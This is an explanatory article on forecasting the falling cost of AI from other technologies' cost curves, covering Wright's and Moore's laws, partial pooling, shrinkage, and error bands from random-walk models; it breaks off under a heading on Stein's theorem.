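# Forecasting AI progress from the progress rates of other technologies: pooling, shrinkage and outliers

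## Technology cost curves and the ways to pool them

Forecasters usually estimate how fast a technology will improve from its past costs. Economists and engineers have collected cost records for solar modules, computer memory, industrial chemicals, beer and dozens of other products. In most of these records, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage differs enormously between products. The cost of artificial intelligence has fallen very steeply, but the record is only a few years long. A forecaster can extend that trend as it stands or use the history of other technologies to moderate the estimate. Statisticians call the second approach pooling, and it can give the other technologies more or less influence on the estimate.

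### Performance curves and the log rate

A performance curve tracks a technology's unit cost, or some measure of its performance, over time, usually with one point a year. The unit has to keep its meaning throughout the series. A kilowatt-hour of electricity does, but television sets have improved so much that a later one is hardly the same product. Analysts take the natural logarithm of the cost because a cost that falls by the same percentage every year then traces a straight line. The steepness of that line is the log rate, which is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of unit cost.

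Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the log price of solar modules has fallen by 0.10 a year since 1980. Because e to the power −0.10 is 0.905, each year's price is 90.5% of the previous year's, a fall of 9.5%. Log rates add up over time, so the log price falls by 1.0 in ten years, which leaves the price at 37% of its starting level (e to the power −1.0 is 0.37). The price halves every 6.9 years (0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.10).

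A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. That 2,330-fold fall over 57 years is an average log rate of 0.14 per year. This is higher than the post-1980 rate, so module prices must have fallen faster before 1980 than after.

The log rate and the yearly percentage fall in cost are almost equal at small values but differ at large ones. For example, a log rate of 1.10 means the cost falls by 67% a year, to a third of its previous level.

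### Moore's law, Wright's law and the identity that links them

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised form of his law drops the chips and keeps the exponential: a technology's unit cost falls exponentially with time. The older rival comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. As Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, write them, with B for a constant that differs between the two:

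Moore's law: cost = B · e^(−m·t)

Wright's law: cost = B · x^(−w)

Here t is time in years, m is the log rate and x is cumulative production. The learning exponent w is the fall in log cost for each unit rise in log cumulative production. With an exponent of 0.33, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.33), or about 0.80, which is the 20% saving that early studies reported.

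The laws sound like rival theories of progress. Moore's has cost falling with the calendar whatever anyone does, while people often read Wright's as learning by doing, so that a society which builds more solar panels gets cheaper ones sooner. Yet on most data they give nearly the same forecast, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially, at a rate g a year:

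1. Wright's law in logarithms: log cost = constant − w · log x
2. Exponential growth of production: log x = constant + g · t
3. Put the second into the first: log cost = constant − (w · g) · t

The third line is Moore's law with m = w · g, where m is the rate at which log cost falls, w is the learning exponent, and g is the rate at which log cumulative production grows.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated the three quantities separately for 51 technologies, so the identity can be checked. In their solar series, which is longer than the one above, the exponent is 0.380 and log cumulative production grows by 0.318 a year. The product is 0.121, the same as the log rate measured directly. For transistors the product is 0.494 against a measured 0.498. Wind turbines fit badly, at 0.025 against 0.038, and their production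 was among the most erratic in the set. In a talk abstract that the Oxford Martin School published as *Dr Béla Nagy, Santa Fe Institute*, Nagy wrote that every technology studied so far fitted Sahal's framework "neatly". That slightly overstates the fit for wind turbines, but the general pattern holds.

By the same identity, a technology can have a high log rate of improvement because its learning exponent is high or because its cumulative production grows fast. Transistors improve fast largely because the world makes so many more of them every year. Milk has a learning exponent of 2.59, three times that of transistors, but improves by only 2% a year because its cumulative production grows by less than 1% a year. Milk's exponent is probably too high, since Lafond and colleagues had to guess how much milk farmers produced before the data begin, and that guess matters most for slow-growing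 products.

The two laws therefore make different predictions when production stops growing at a steady rate. If solar production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's would predict no change in the rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of uneven production to tell which is right. More must eventually appear, because no product's output grows exponentially forever. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, forecast technologies that follow S-curves, which climb exponentially at first and then level off. Under Wright's law, a technology's log rate should decline as its S-curve flattens. Lafond and colleagues warn that the correlation between cost and production does not establish that production drives cost down, because a cheaper product also sells more.

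For a forecast of business as usual, though, the choice of law matters little. Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies using hindcasts, which are forecasts made from a past date with only earlier data and then checked against what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined the two, with time and cumulative production as separate causes, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. Ten or twenty data points are rarely enough to estimate more than one rate of progress per technology, and five may not be enough to estimate even one reliably. This shortage of data makes it appealing to borrow from other technologies.

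### The Performance Curve Database

Nearly all of this work draws on the Performance Curve Database, an online collection that Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports and market research. For their 2013 paper, they kept every data series that used the same unit throughout and included both cost (or price) and production for at least ten years with no gaps. That left 62 technologies, which they sorted into chemicals, hardware, energy and other.

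Farmer and Lafond started from the same database, removed near-duplicates and added some series of their own. They took solar module prices from consulting firms' releases, the cost of nuclear electricity from studies of American reactors, and the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome from another public series. The resulting data set covers 66 technologies and is available in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023). The shortest series, for the sweetener sorbitol, covers eight years, and the longest, for American milk, covers 79. Many of the chemical series stop around 1970 because they come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

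Farmer and Lafond were interested in technologies that improve, so they tested each series for a statistically significant fall in cost and excluded the 13 that failed, including crude oil, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. Most later comparisons refer to the remaining 53. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of his Oxford group's work on forecasting from performance curves.

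These entries from the table in Farmer and Lafond illustrate the range. The last row is a hypothetical AI series, and the last two columns are conversions from the log rate.

| Technology | Log rate | Change in cost per year | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity | −0.13 | rises 14% | rises 3.7-fold |
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | falls 2% | falls 1.2-fold |
| Beer (Japan) | 0.03 | falls 3% | falls 1.35-fold |
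| Solar modules | 0.10 | falls 9.5% | falls 2.7-fold |
| Transistors | 0.50 | falls 39% | falls 150-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | falls 57% | falls 4,400-fold |
| AI (illustration) | 1.10 | falls 67% | falls 60,000-fold |

The milk entry is a measure of performance instead of cost, which is one of several ways the collection is "motley", as Farmer and Lafond call it.

The whole group is more lopsided than the six real entries suggest. Of the 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals, so any average over the group mostly reflects mid-century chemical plants. Forty-eight of the technologies have log rates between 0.01 and 0.12. The other five are far higher: laser diodes at 0.36, computer memory at 0.45, transistors at 0.50, hard disks at 0.58 and DNA sequencing at 0.84. Lafond and colleagues also caution that the series come from published studies of learning curves and are not a representative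 sample of technologies.

*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports that Magee and colleagues also found a wide range of yearly improvement rates, from 3.1% to 65%, across a set of technological domains they assembled themselves.

### Three ways to pool

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster has yearly cost data on three products and wants to estimate a log rate of change for each. A plastic has twenty steady yearly changes that average 0.05, and a turbine has twenty equally steady changes that average 0.10. A new sensor has only three changes, which vary widely and average 0.30.

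With no pooling, each product's estimated rate comes from its own data alone, so the sensor gets its own average, 0.30. Complete pooling assumes that all three products share one rate and estimates it from all 43 changes, which gives 0.09. Partial pooling assumes that each product has its own rate but that these rates come from a common distribution, so each product's data also help estimate the others' rates. The sensor's estimate then falls between its own average and the group's.

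| Product | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic, 20 steady changes | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Turbine, 20 steady changes | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Sensor, 3 erratic changes | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The estimates in the last column are based on a standard deviation of 0.10 for true rates around their average, and of 0.15 for the sensor's yearly changes and 0.05 for those of the other two. Partial pooling pulls estimates towards the group average, which is called shrinkage. It barely moves the estimates from long, steady records but moves the one from the short, noisy record a good deal. The effect is large over time. After ten years, the sensor's predicted price is 5% of its present price under no pooling, 40% under complete pooling and about 10% under partial pooling.

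*Hierarchical Models are Exciting*, a chapter of the online textbook *Bayes Rules!*, shows how complete pooling and no pooling each go wrong, using data on 36 runners in their fifties and sixties who repeatedly entered a ten-mile race in Washington. Complete pooling of all 252 results suggests that runners slow by 0.27 minutes for each year of age, too little for the model to distinguish from no slowing at all. Looked at individually, almost all the runners slowed faster than that. No pooling, which fits each runner separately, captures these individual trends but fails for runners with few results. One runner happened to get faster over five races, so a model fitted to those races alone predicts that the runner will still be getting faster at 62. Partial pooling pulls that runner's trend towards those of the other 35.

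AI has roughly this kind of record, with five points and a striking trend. But the analogy assumes that the reasoning behind correcting the fast runner's estimate also applies to AI. That correction is sensible because ageing affects all runners in much the same way, and nobody has offered a reason why this one should be exempt.

*A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) describes partial pooling as giving each group its own parameter, with all the parameters drawn from a group-level distribution that has a mean and a variance. For cost curves, the mean is the average log rate, and the square root of the variance is the between-technology spread, which is the standard deviation of true rates across technologies. When this spread is wide, shrinkage is weak.

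Nagy and colleagues came close to this idea in 2013, when they wrote that any given technology can be viewed as "drawn from an ensemble". They used partial pooling for the size of each technology's forecast errors, but not for the rates of progress.

### Exchangeability

The premise in the runners' case is called exchangeability. A forecaster judges a set of technologies exchangeable if, before seeing the data, they have no reason to expect one technology's rate to be higher or lower than another's. Shuffling the names on the series would then leave the forecaster's expectations unchanged. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) uses the example of hospitals, which a person judges exchangeable if they think the hospitals' labels carry no information. The simplest form of partial pooling depends on this judgement.

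Exchangeability is a weaker condition than it sounds. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to exchangeable models of schools because schools plainly differ. Andrew Gelman, another statistician, replies in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) that Kempthorne had mistaken "exchangeable" for "identical". Exchangeable schools can differ by any amount, provided that nobody can say beforehand which will be the good ones. So the gap between the progress rates of milk (0.02) and DNA sequencing (0.84) is no objection to pooling them. The model already accounts for such gaps, because a wider spread of rates weakens the pull toward the average.

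The 53 technologies are hard to treat as exchangeable because people know something beforehand about which will improve faster. Almost anyone asked in 1970 whether beer or transistors would get cheaper faster could have made an informed guess. Gelman suggests putting such knowledge into the model, for instance as a variable that records whether a technology is electronic, so that the model pools each technology towards others like it. In the comments on his post, a reader named Erik argued that exchangeability is a choice about which information to use. In his example, a medical trial we know nothing about is exchangeable with every trial in a large database, but once we learn that it is a phase 2 trial, we should compare it with other phase 2 trials.

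By the same logic, AI could belong with all 53 technologies, with the five fast ones, or with some group of software products not in the database. Exchangeability is judged before seeing the data, so a fast AI record does not in itself violate it. Some technology has to be the fastest. To reject exchangeability, we would need a reason to expect AI to be fast that doesn't come from the cost series.

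### How much should other technologies count?

Estimates of AI's rate of progress are high and rough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) discusses an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with openly downloadable models fell 3.22-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. This is a log rate of 1.17, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.43 to 1.91 (1.54-fold to 6.75-fold a year). The interval extends from below the rate for transistors to more than twice the rate for DNA sequencing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving mathematics problems fell 3.23-fold a year on one test and 24.5-fold on another.

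Suppose the cost in an AI series has fallen threefold a year, a log rate of 1.10, and only five yearly changes are known. If that is the true rate and it continues, the cost will fall about 240-fold over the next five years. If the true rate is that of transistors, and the cost fell faster in the five recorded years by chance, it will fall 12-fold. Five yearly changes may not be enough to distinguish these cases, and there are four broad views on what data from other technologies can add.

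One option is to keep AI's rate of 1.10 as the forecast and use other technologies only to estimate how large the forecast errors tend to be, as Farmer and Lafond do for solar modules. Another is to shrink 1.10 towards the average of all technologies, on the view that a short and extreme record is probably partly due to luck. A third is to shrink it only towards technologies that share AI's features, such as other kinds of computing, on the view that technologies like polystyrene provide little information about AI. Some would instead treat AI as an outlier whose rate comes from outside the group's distribution, and give the group's average little or no weight.

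## Pooling the forecast errors but not the rates

Farmer and Lafond estimate each technology's rate of progress separately and use the other technologies only to estimate how wrong such forecasts tend to be. Applied to AI, their method would forecast a threefold fall in cost every year, with a very wide uncertainty band.

One argument for this approach is that the accuracy of its forecasts is known. Expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, and readers could not tell that from the forecasts themselves. Extrapolated trends can be just as wrong, but a forecaster can extrapolate dozens of trends using only the data available in 1960 or 1990 and count how many were wrong.

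### A random walk with drift

Most analysts who fit Moore's law draw the best straight line through the logarithm of cost. This treats every departure from the line as temporary, so a cost above the line this year should drop back to it. Nagy and colleagues fitted their laws this way. Solar costs had risen above trend in the last years of their data because materials had become expensive, so their solar forecast begins with a sudden drop in the first year.

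Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + noise

Here μ is the log rate, or drift. The noise is a random shock, drawn each year from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar modules by 10%, the next forecast fall starts from the higher price. On average, this model forecast better than the straight line, especially a few years ahead.

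To forecast, they estimate μ as the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost. (In the earlier formula for Moore's law, m was the log rate; from here on it is the number of changes.) This average equals the log cost now minus the log cost m years ago, divided by m. The prices in between cancel in the sum and affect only the estimate of K.

For an AI series with five yearly changes, the estimated rate depends only on the first and last prices. If the first recorded price were double the correct price, the estimated log rate would be 0.14 too high (0.693 divided by 5).

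The point forecast of log cost τ years ahead is the current log cost minus μτ, where μ is the estimated annual rate of decline. Because the noise is symmetric in logarithms, its exponential is a forecast of the median cost.

### The error formula

Suppose first that the forecaster knows K. The forecast can still miss for two reasons.

A new shock with variance K² arrives each year. The shocks are independent, so their sum over τ years has variance τ · K².

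The estimated rate will also be off, because it is an average of m noisy changes and so has variance K²/m. The same error recurs in every year of the forecast, so the resulting forecast error grows in proportion to τ and has variance τ² · K²/m.

The expected squared error is the sum of the two, K² · (τ + τ²/m). In practice the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, and a handful of changes will sometimes look calmer than the technology really is. Dividing an error by a K that is too small makes it look enormous. Allowing for this adds a factor in front:

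expected squared error, in units of estimated K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

With 33 yearly changes the factor is 1.07 and hardly matters. With five it is 2, and with three the expected squared error is infinite. These values come from the formula:

| Horizon (τ) | New shocks (τ) | Error in the rate (τ²/m), 5 changes | Normalised squared error, 5 changes | Normalised squared error, 20 changes |
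|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 20 | 7 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 60 | 17 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 200 | 45 |

When the rate is estimated from five yearly changes, the error in that estimate adds as much variance to a five-year forecast as future shocks do, and four times as much to a twenty-year forecast. A better estimate of the rate would reduce the variance from that error, but nothing can reduce the variance from future shocks.

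### One distribution for every technology

Dividing by K, the technology's volatility, makes misses comparable across technologies. K is 0.24 for transistors and 0.09 for polystyrene. Suppose a five-year forecast misses by 0.72 in logs for transistors, so that the price is about twice the forecast, and by 0.27 for polystyrene, so that the price is about 31% above the forecast. Both misses are three times the technology's yearly noise, so by that measure the two forecasts did equally badly.

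Farmer and Lafond also divide the errors by the square root of τ + τ²/m, which removes the effect of the horizon. According to the model, the resulting errors follow a Student distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom for every technology and forecast horizon. This distribution resembles the normal one but has fatter tails, because K is estimated from few points. Errors for beer, transistors and acrylic fibre can therefore be pooled. A typical series has only 15 or 20 points, far too few to test a forecasting method, but pooling gives thousands of errors to test it on.

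The actual errors were larger than this simple version predicts. Years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another, as do slow years. Averaging prices within each year can be enough to produce this pattern. To capture it, Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. For long records and distant horizons, this multiplies the expected squared error by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

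They used one value of θ for all 53 technologies because separate estimates were unreliable. When they estimated θ for each technology, the results ranged from −1 to 1, and eight landed at one of those extremes, a sign that the estimation had failed. Of the other 45, 35 were positive. They describe the choice of a shared value as a "classic bias-variance trade-off". A shared value is somewhat wrong for almost every technology (bias), but separate estimates from so few points are so erratic (variance) that they make the forecasts worse.

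This argument for pooling is applied fully to θ, which is pooled completely, and not at all to μ. Treating them differently is defensible, because technologies plainly differ in their rates. Milk has improved at about 0.02 a year over 79 years and transistors at 0.50 over 38, and chance could not produce a gap that large. The differences in estimated θ could easily be chance, though the authors would be surprised if θ were the same for every technology. The defence is weaker for short records, since a rate estimated from five changes can be about as erratic as the estimates of θ that the authors discarded.

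### What the hindcasts found

The hindcasts cover the 53 improving technologies. For each one, Farmer and Lafond started from every year with at least five earlier yearly changes, estimated the rate and volatility from the latest five, and forecast every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. They chose five-change windows to get as many test forecasts as possible and did not recommend them for real use, but the AI example also has five yearly changes.

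Forecasts made from neighbouring years overlap, so their errors are not independent and ordinary significance tests would be misleading. The paper instead applies the same procedure to simulated data sets with the same lengths, rates and volatilities as the real one. The spread of the simulated results shows how far the real errors could differ from the theory by chance.

With θ set to 0, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, and the test rejected it decisively. The model did better with θ set to 0.25, the average of the individual estimates, but the test still rejected it, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.011. It passed with θ set to 0.63, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.21.

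The value 0.63 fits well partly because it was chosen to match the size of the errors. That choice did not guarantee that one value would fit 20 horizons at once, or that the errors would have the shape of a Student distribution. Still, the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that the shared parameter captures more than runs of good and bad years. It also includes the effect of anything else that makes forecasts worse than they would be under a steady random walk, such as changing rates. That does little harm for someone who only wants error bars of the right width for technologies like these 53. It is a bigger concern for a technology whose rate might change in ways theirs did not.

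Forecast errors fell as the window grew from 4 to 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, by about as much as the formula predicts when rates are constant. If rates varied a lot over time, older data would be misleading and short windows would give better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond conclude that forecasters should use all the available data, though fewer than a third of the series are long enough to test windows above 16.

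The forecasts showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast. Few series are long enough to test those horizons, so this is only weak evidence that extending a steep trend for 15 or 20 years would overestimate progress.

The mix of technologies behind the 6,391 forecasts matters for AI. The number of forecasts from a series grows with roughly the square of its length until the 20-year limit takes effect. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, American milk accounts for about 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. The five fast technologies together account for about 1,040, nearly all from transistors and computer memory. DNA sequencing, the only one with a log rate above 0.6, contributes 28, none of them more than seven years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found the same general picture when they gave every technology equal weight and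 when they dropped a random half of them. Those checks show that the method works for the kinds of technology in the collection, but nobody has used these data to test a ten-year forecast for anything improving nearly as fast as AI.

The choice of technologies also helps the method a little, because 13 series were excluded based on their full records, and a forecaster in 1960 could not have known which ones to exclude.

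### Solar modules to 2030

As a worked example, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, when they cost $0.82 per watt. They used all 33 yearly changes, a log rate of 0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and the shared θ of 0.63. Only θ came from other technologies. The volatility is high partly because module prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s.

They expected solar module prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% probability that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a median 2030 price of about 15 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% band from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. They also asked when solar would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price was not expected to change. The probability reaches 50% in about 2024, however volatile the rival's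 price is, because that price is as likely to rise as to fall.

For 2024 the same formula gives a median of 27 cents and a 95% band from 6 cents to $1.24. Later figures allow a rough check. TaiyangNews's *IRENA* reports that the International Renewable Energy Agency put the cost of building a large solar plant at $691 per kilowatt in 2024. That is 69 cents a watt for everything, including modules, inverters and labour, which is less than modules alone cost in 2013. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that prices for all types of module fell sharply between 2022 and 2025 and levelled off into early 2026.

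Prices did keep falling, but these figures are too coarse to show whether 10% a year was too fast or too slow. A stricter test would need one continuous price series, but Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three. It uses Farmer and Lafond's data for 2004 to 2009 and benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe from 2010 onwards.

Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, within a range of 0.4 to 11. Interpolating between these forecasts gives 3.9 cents for 2024. Nagy and colleagues put the cost at large plants at about two-thirds of the household figure, or 2.6 cents. The actual global average in 2024 was 4.3 cents, according to TaiyangNews. Costs therefore fell more slowly than forecast, though inflation since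 2009 explains part of the gap, and the error is well within the range they gave for a forecast 15 years ahead.

### Would a different law forecast better?

If another formula forecast much better than a constant rate, there would be little reason to build error bars around the constant rate. Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas that predict cost from different variables, and found that Wright's law forecast slightly better than Moore's.

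| Law | Cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the previous year | close to Wright |
| Moore | time | slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | the current year's production | worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | the current year's and cumulative production | worse at long horizons |
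| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | too erratic to keep |

Goddard's law attributes falling costs to economies of scale alone, so its poor forecasts at short horizons suggest that experience also lowers costs. But it was not much worse than the other laws, which suggests that scale matters a great deal too.

To compare the laws, Nagy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 37,745 forecast errors. They found that the square root of the error, measured in base-10 logarithms, grows linearly with the forecast horizon. It starts between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the law, and rises by about 0.025 for each year ahead. For a law in the middle of that range, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

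Fitting a separate line for every technology and law would have taken 620 parameters. The model used 16 because it partially pooled the forecast errors, treating each technology's departure from the average line as a draw from a shared distribution. These departures were about ten times larger than the differences between the laws, so forecast error depends far more on the technology than on the formula used.

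Farmer and Lafond later criticised this study for its straight-line fits and for the ad hoc assumptions it needed to combine different forecast horizons. Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law again on 51 products, using the newer method, a random walk with shared autocorrelation. They excluded DNA sequencing because it had no production data.

Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by supplying the actual figures for future production, which its forecasts need and no real forecaster would have. Wright's law still won only narrowly, and in the great majority of cases both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. These results are much closer to those of Nagy's group than to those of an earlier study by Stephan Alberth, which had found Wright's law far superior.

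The reason is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out yearly changes. For polystyrene, yearly log growth had a standard deviation of 0.36 for output but 0.15 for cumulative output. When cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time. Lafond and colleagues show that if this rate is constant, the error formula for Wright's law becomes the one for Moore's law. A learning exponent is easier to estimate when production has sometimes jumped and sometimes stalled.

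For solar modules, the two laws gave almost the same forecast and uncertainty bands. So a forecaster without production data for AI loses little by using time alone, provided production keeps growing as it has.

The two papers differ on how wide the bands should be because the group has not settled on a single value for the autocorrelation. Lafond and colleagues used the average of the individual estimates as their shared value, which was 0.19 for Wright's law, although matching the errors would have suggested a value nearer 0.4. For long records, using Farmer and Lafond's 0.63 instead of 0.19 widens the band by about 18% in logs.

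### The error band for the AI example

The AI cost series in the running example falls threefold a year, a log rate of 1.10, over five yearly changes. The band around its forecast depends on its volatility, which is hard to estimate from five changes. Other technologies can also provide an estimate, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the log rate, and this line accounts for 87% of the variation. They know of no reason to have expected this relationship. One possibility is that investors in technology face the usual trade-off between risk and return.

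At a log rate of 1.10, the line gives a volatility of 0.86. What follows is an illustration and not a published forecast:

1. At five years, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/5, or 10. Its square root, 3.16, times 0.86 gives 2.72.
2. With five changes, the errors follow a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, in which 80% of values lie within 1.53 of zero. The 80% band is therefore 4.2 either side of the forecast.
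3. The forecast is a fall of 5.5 in log cost (1.10 times 5). The band runs from 1.3 to 9.7.

Converted back to costs, with the ten-year band and the versions that include the shared autocorrelation, the results are:

| Horizon | Forecast fall in cost | 80% band, θ = 0 | 80% band, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 240-fold | 4-fold to 16,000-fold | 1.2-fold to 50,000-fold |
| 10 years | 60,000-fold | 45-fold to 80 million-fold | 5-fold to 700 million-fold |

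The last column is approximate, since the formula with autocorrelation is not very accurate for records this short. On these numbers, the chance that AI costs more in five years than it does now is 6% without autocorrelation and 9% with it.

The width of the forecast band depends heavily on the volatility. The straight-line fit extrapolates beyond the fastest technology in the data and gives a volatility of 0.86, while a curved fit that Farmer and Lafond also report gives 0.54. Using 0.54 narrows the five-year band, without autocorrelation, to between 18-fold and 3,400-fold. If AI were as steady as transistors have been, with a volatility of 0.24, the band would run from 76-fold to 780-fold. An analyst with a real AI series would normally use its own volatility, but an estimate from five changes could easily be off by a factor of two.

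A strength of the method is that its forecasts are no more certain than five data points can justify. A forecaster who extends the AI trend and reports only the 240-fold fall leaves out most of what matters about the forecast.

The upper half of the band is much harder to accept. With a volatility of 0.86, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.38 (0.86 divided by the square root of 5), and a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03 to about 2.2. A rate of 2.2 means that cost falls ninefold every year. The method gives 2.2 as much weight as 0.03, although many technologies in the collection have rates near 0.03 and the fastest has a rate of 0.84. Farmer and Lafond use the other 52 technologies to estimate how noisy progress is, but not to estimate which rates are common.

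### The Oxford programme and AI

Farmer now leads the Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change, which he presented in an April 2026 public talk announced in the Oxford Martin School's *Which technologies will shape our future?* (2026). According to INET Oxford, which houses his group, the programme studies the energy transition and AI, both how quickly AI tools spread and how quickly their capabilities improve. The programme also plans a public data resource on technological change, which Our World in Data will host.

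The programme has yet to publish a forecast for AI. The one paper on its list of recent publications, by Wagenvoort and colleagues (August 2026), names AI among the transitions that need forecasting, but its forecasts are for solar and wind power. The paper is about how widely people use a technology, not what it costs.

Its method is still relevant because it borrows more from other technologies than the cost forecasts did. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), the doctoral thesis that includes the paper, describes a search of 1,362 historical series that yielded 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The method uses one S-curve shape and one autocorrelation parameter for all of them. Each technology has its own growth rate, but the forecaster starts from a prior, a range of plausible values based on the growth rates of the whole collection. When a technology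 has only a short record, the prior keeps its estimated growth rate close to those of the others. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual use were typically within a factor of two of the truth, in some cases many decades ahead.

Wagenvoort also found that newer technologies have tended to spread faster than older ones, though he warns that this may partly reflect how the sample was selected. The 120 technologies had all reached at least 80% of their final level, so a recent one could qualify only by spreading quickly. If the trend is real, a prior built from canals and railways will underestimate how fast a new technology spreads.

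## Shrinking AI's rate towards the cross-technology average

A forecaster can treat falling costs the way Wagenvoort treats adoption, moving a rate estimated from a short record towards the group's average. For the AI series that fell threefold a year over five yearly changes, the estimated log rate then lies somewhere between AI's own 1.10 and the average of other technologies, which is about 0.11. Where it lies depends mostly on how much AI's yearly cost changes vary, which is hard to estimate from only five changes.

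### Why a short, fast record probably overstates the rate

A measured rate is the true rate plus luck, and in a short record the luck can be large. For laser diodes, Farmer and Lafond had 13 years of prices and found a log rate of 0.36. Lafond and colleagues had to drop one of those years because it lacked production data, and the rate fell to 0.29. The price must have dropped about threefold in that single year. Over ten years, the longer record implies a 37-fold fall in cost and the shorter one a 19-fold fall.

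Computer memory has a much longer record of 36 yearly changes, with a rate of 0.45 and a volatility of 0.38. An average of five such changes has a standard error of 0.17 (0.38 divided by the square root of 5). About a third of five-year stretches would therefore have a measured rate above 0.62 or below 0.28, even if the underlying rate never changed.

This luck does harm on average mainly because forecasters don't choose technologies at random. Money, attention and data collection go to technologies that have just had several good years. Suppose that 20 technologies all improve at exactly 0.11 a year, and that each five-year record has a standard error of 0.10. On average, the highest measured rate among the 20 will be 0.30, and people will write about that technology. Even if its data contain no mistake, it is wrong to treat the measured rate as unbiased, because the technology was chosen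 for that high rate.

Farmer and Lafond found no detectable bias in their forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but this doesn't rule out excess optimism after fast spells. They forecast from every year with enough earlier data, so forecasts that were too pessimistic after slow spells could have cancelled out that optimism in the average.

### The two-level normal model

The standard way to correct for luck describes the data at two levels. One covers the noise in each technology's record, and the other covers the real differences between technologies:

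observed rate = true rate + error, where the error is normal with mean 0 and variance s²

true rate = a + difference, where the difference is normal with mean 0 and variance b²

Here a is the group average, b is the spread between technologies, and s is the standard error of the technology's observed rate. Under the random walk with drift, s² equals K²/m, where K is the volatility and m is the number of yearly changes.

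Call the observed rate r and the true rate μ. A candidate value of μ can be implausible because it is far from the observed rate or because it is far from the group average. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two bell curves together, and the peak of the product is where (r − μ)²/s² + (μ − a)²/b² is smallest:

1. Set the derivative to zero: (r − μ)/s² = (μ − a)/b²
2. Multiply both sides by s² · b²: b² · (r − μ) = s² · (μ − a)
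3. Solve for μ: μ = (b² · r + s² · a)/(b² + s²)
4. Rearrange: μ = a + W · (r − a), where W = b²/(b² + s²)

W is the weight on the technology's own data. Observed rates vary across the group with variance b² + s², where b² comes from real differences, so W is the share of the observed variation that is real. A weight of 1 means no pooling and a weight of 0 means complete pooling. The remaining uncertainty about the true rate has variance W · s², which is always less than the s² left by using the technology's own data alone.

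A technology's own data and the group average count equally when s² equals b², which happens after K²/b² yearly changes. That can take a year or two for a steady technology and decades for a volatile one.

### From Stein's theorem to batting averages

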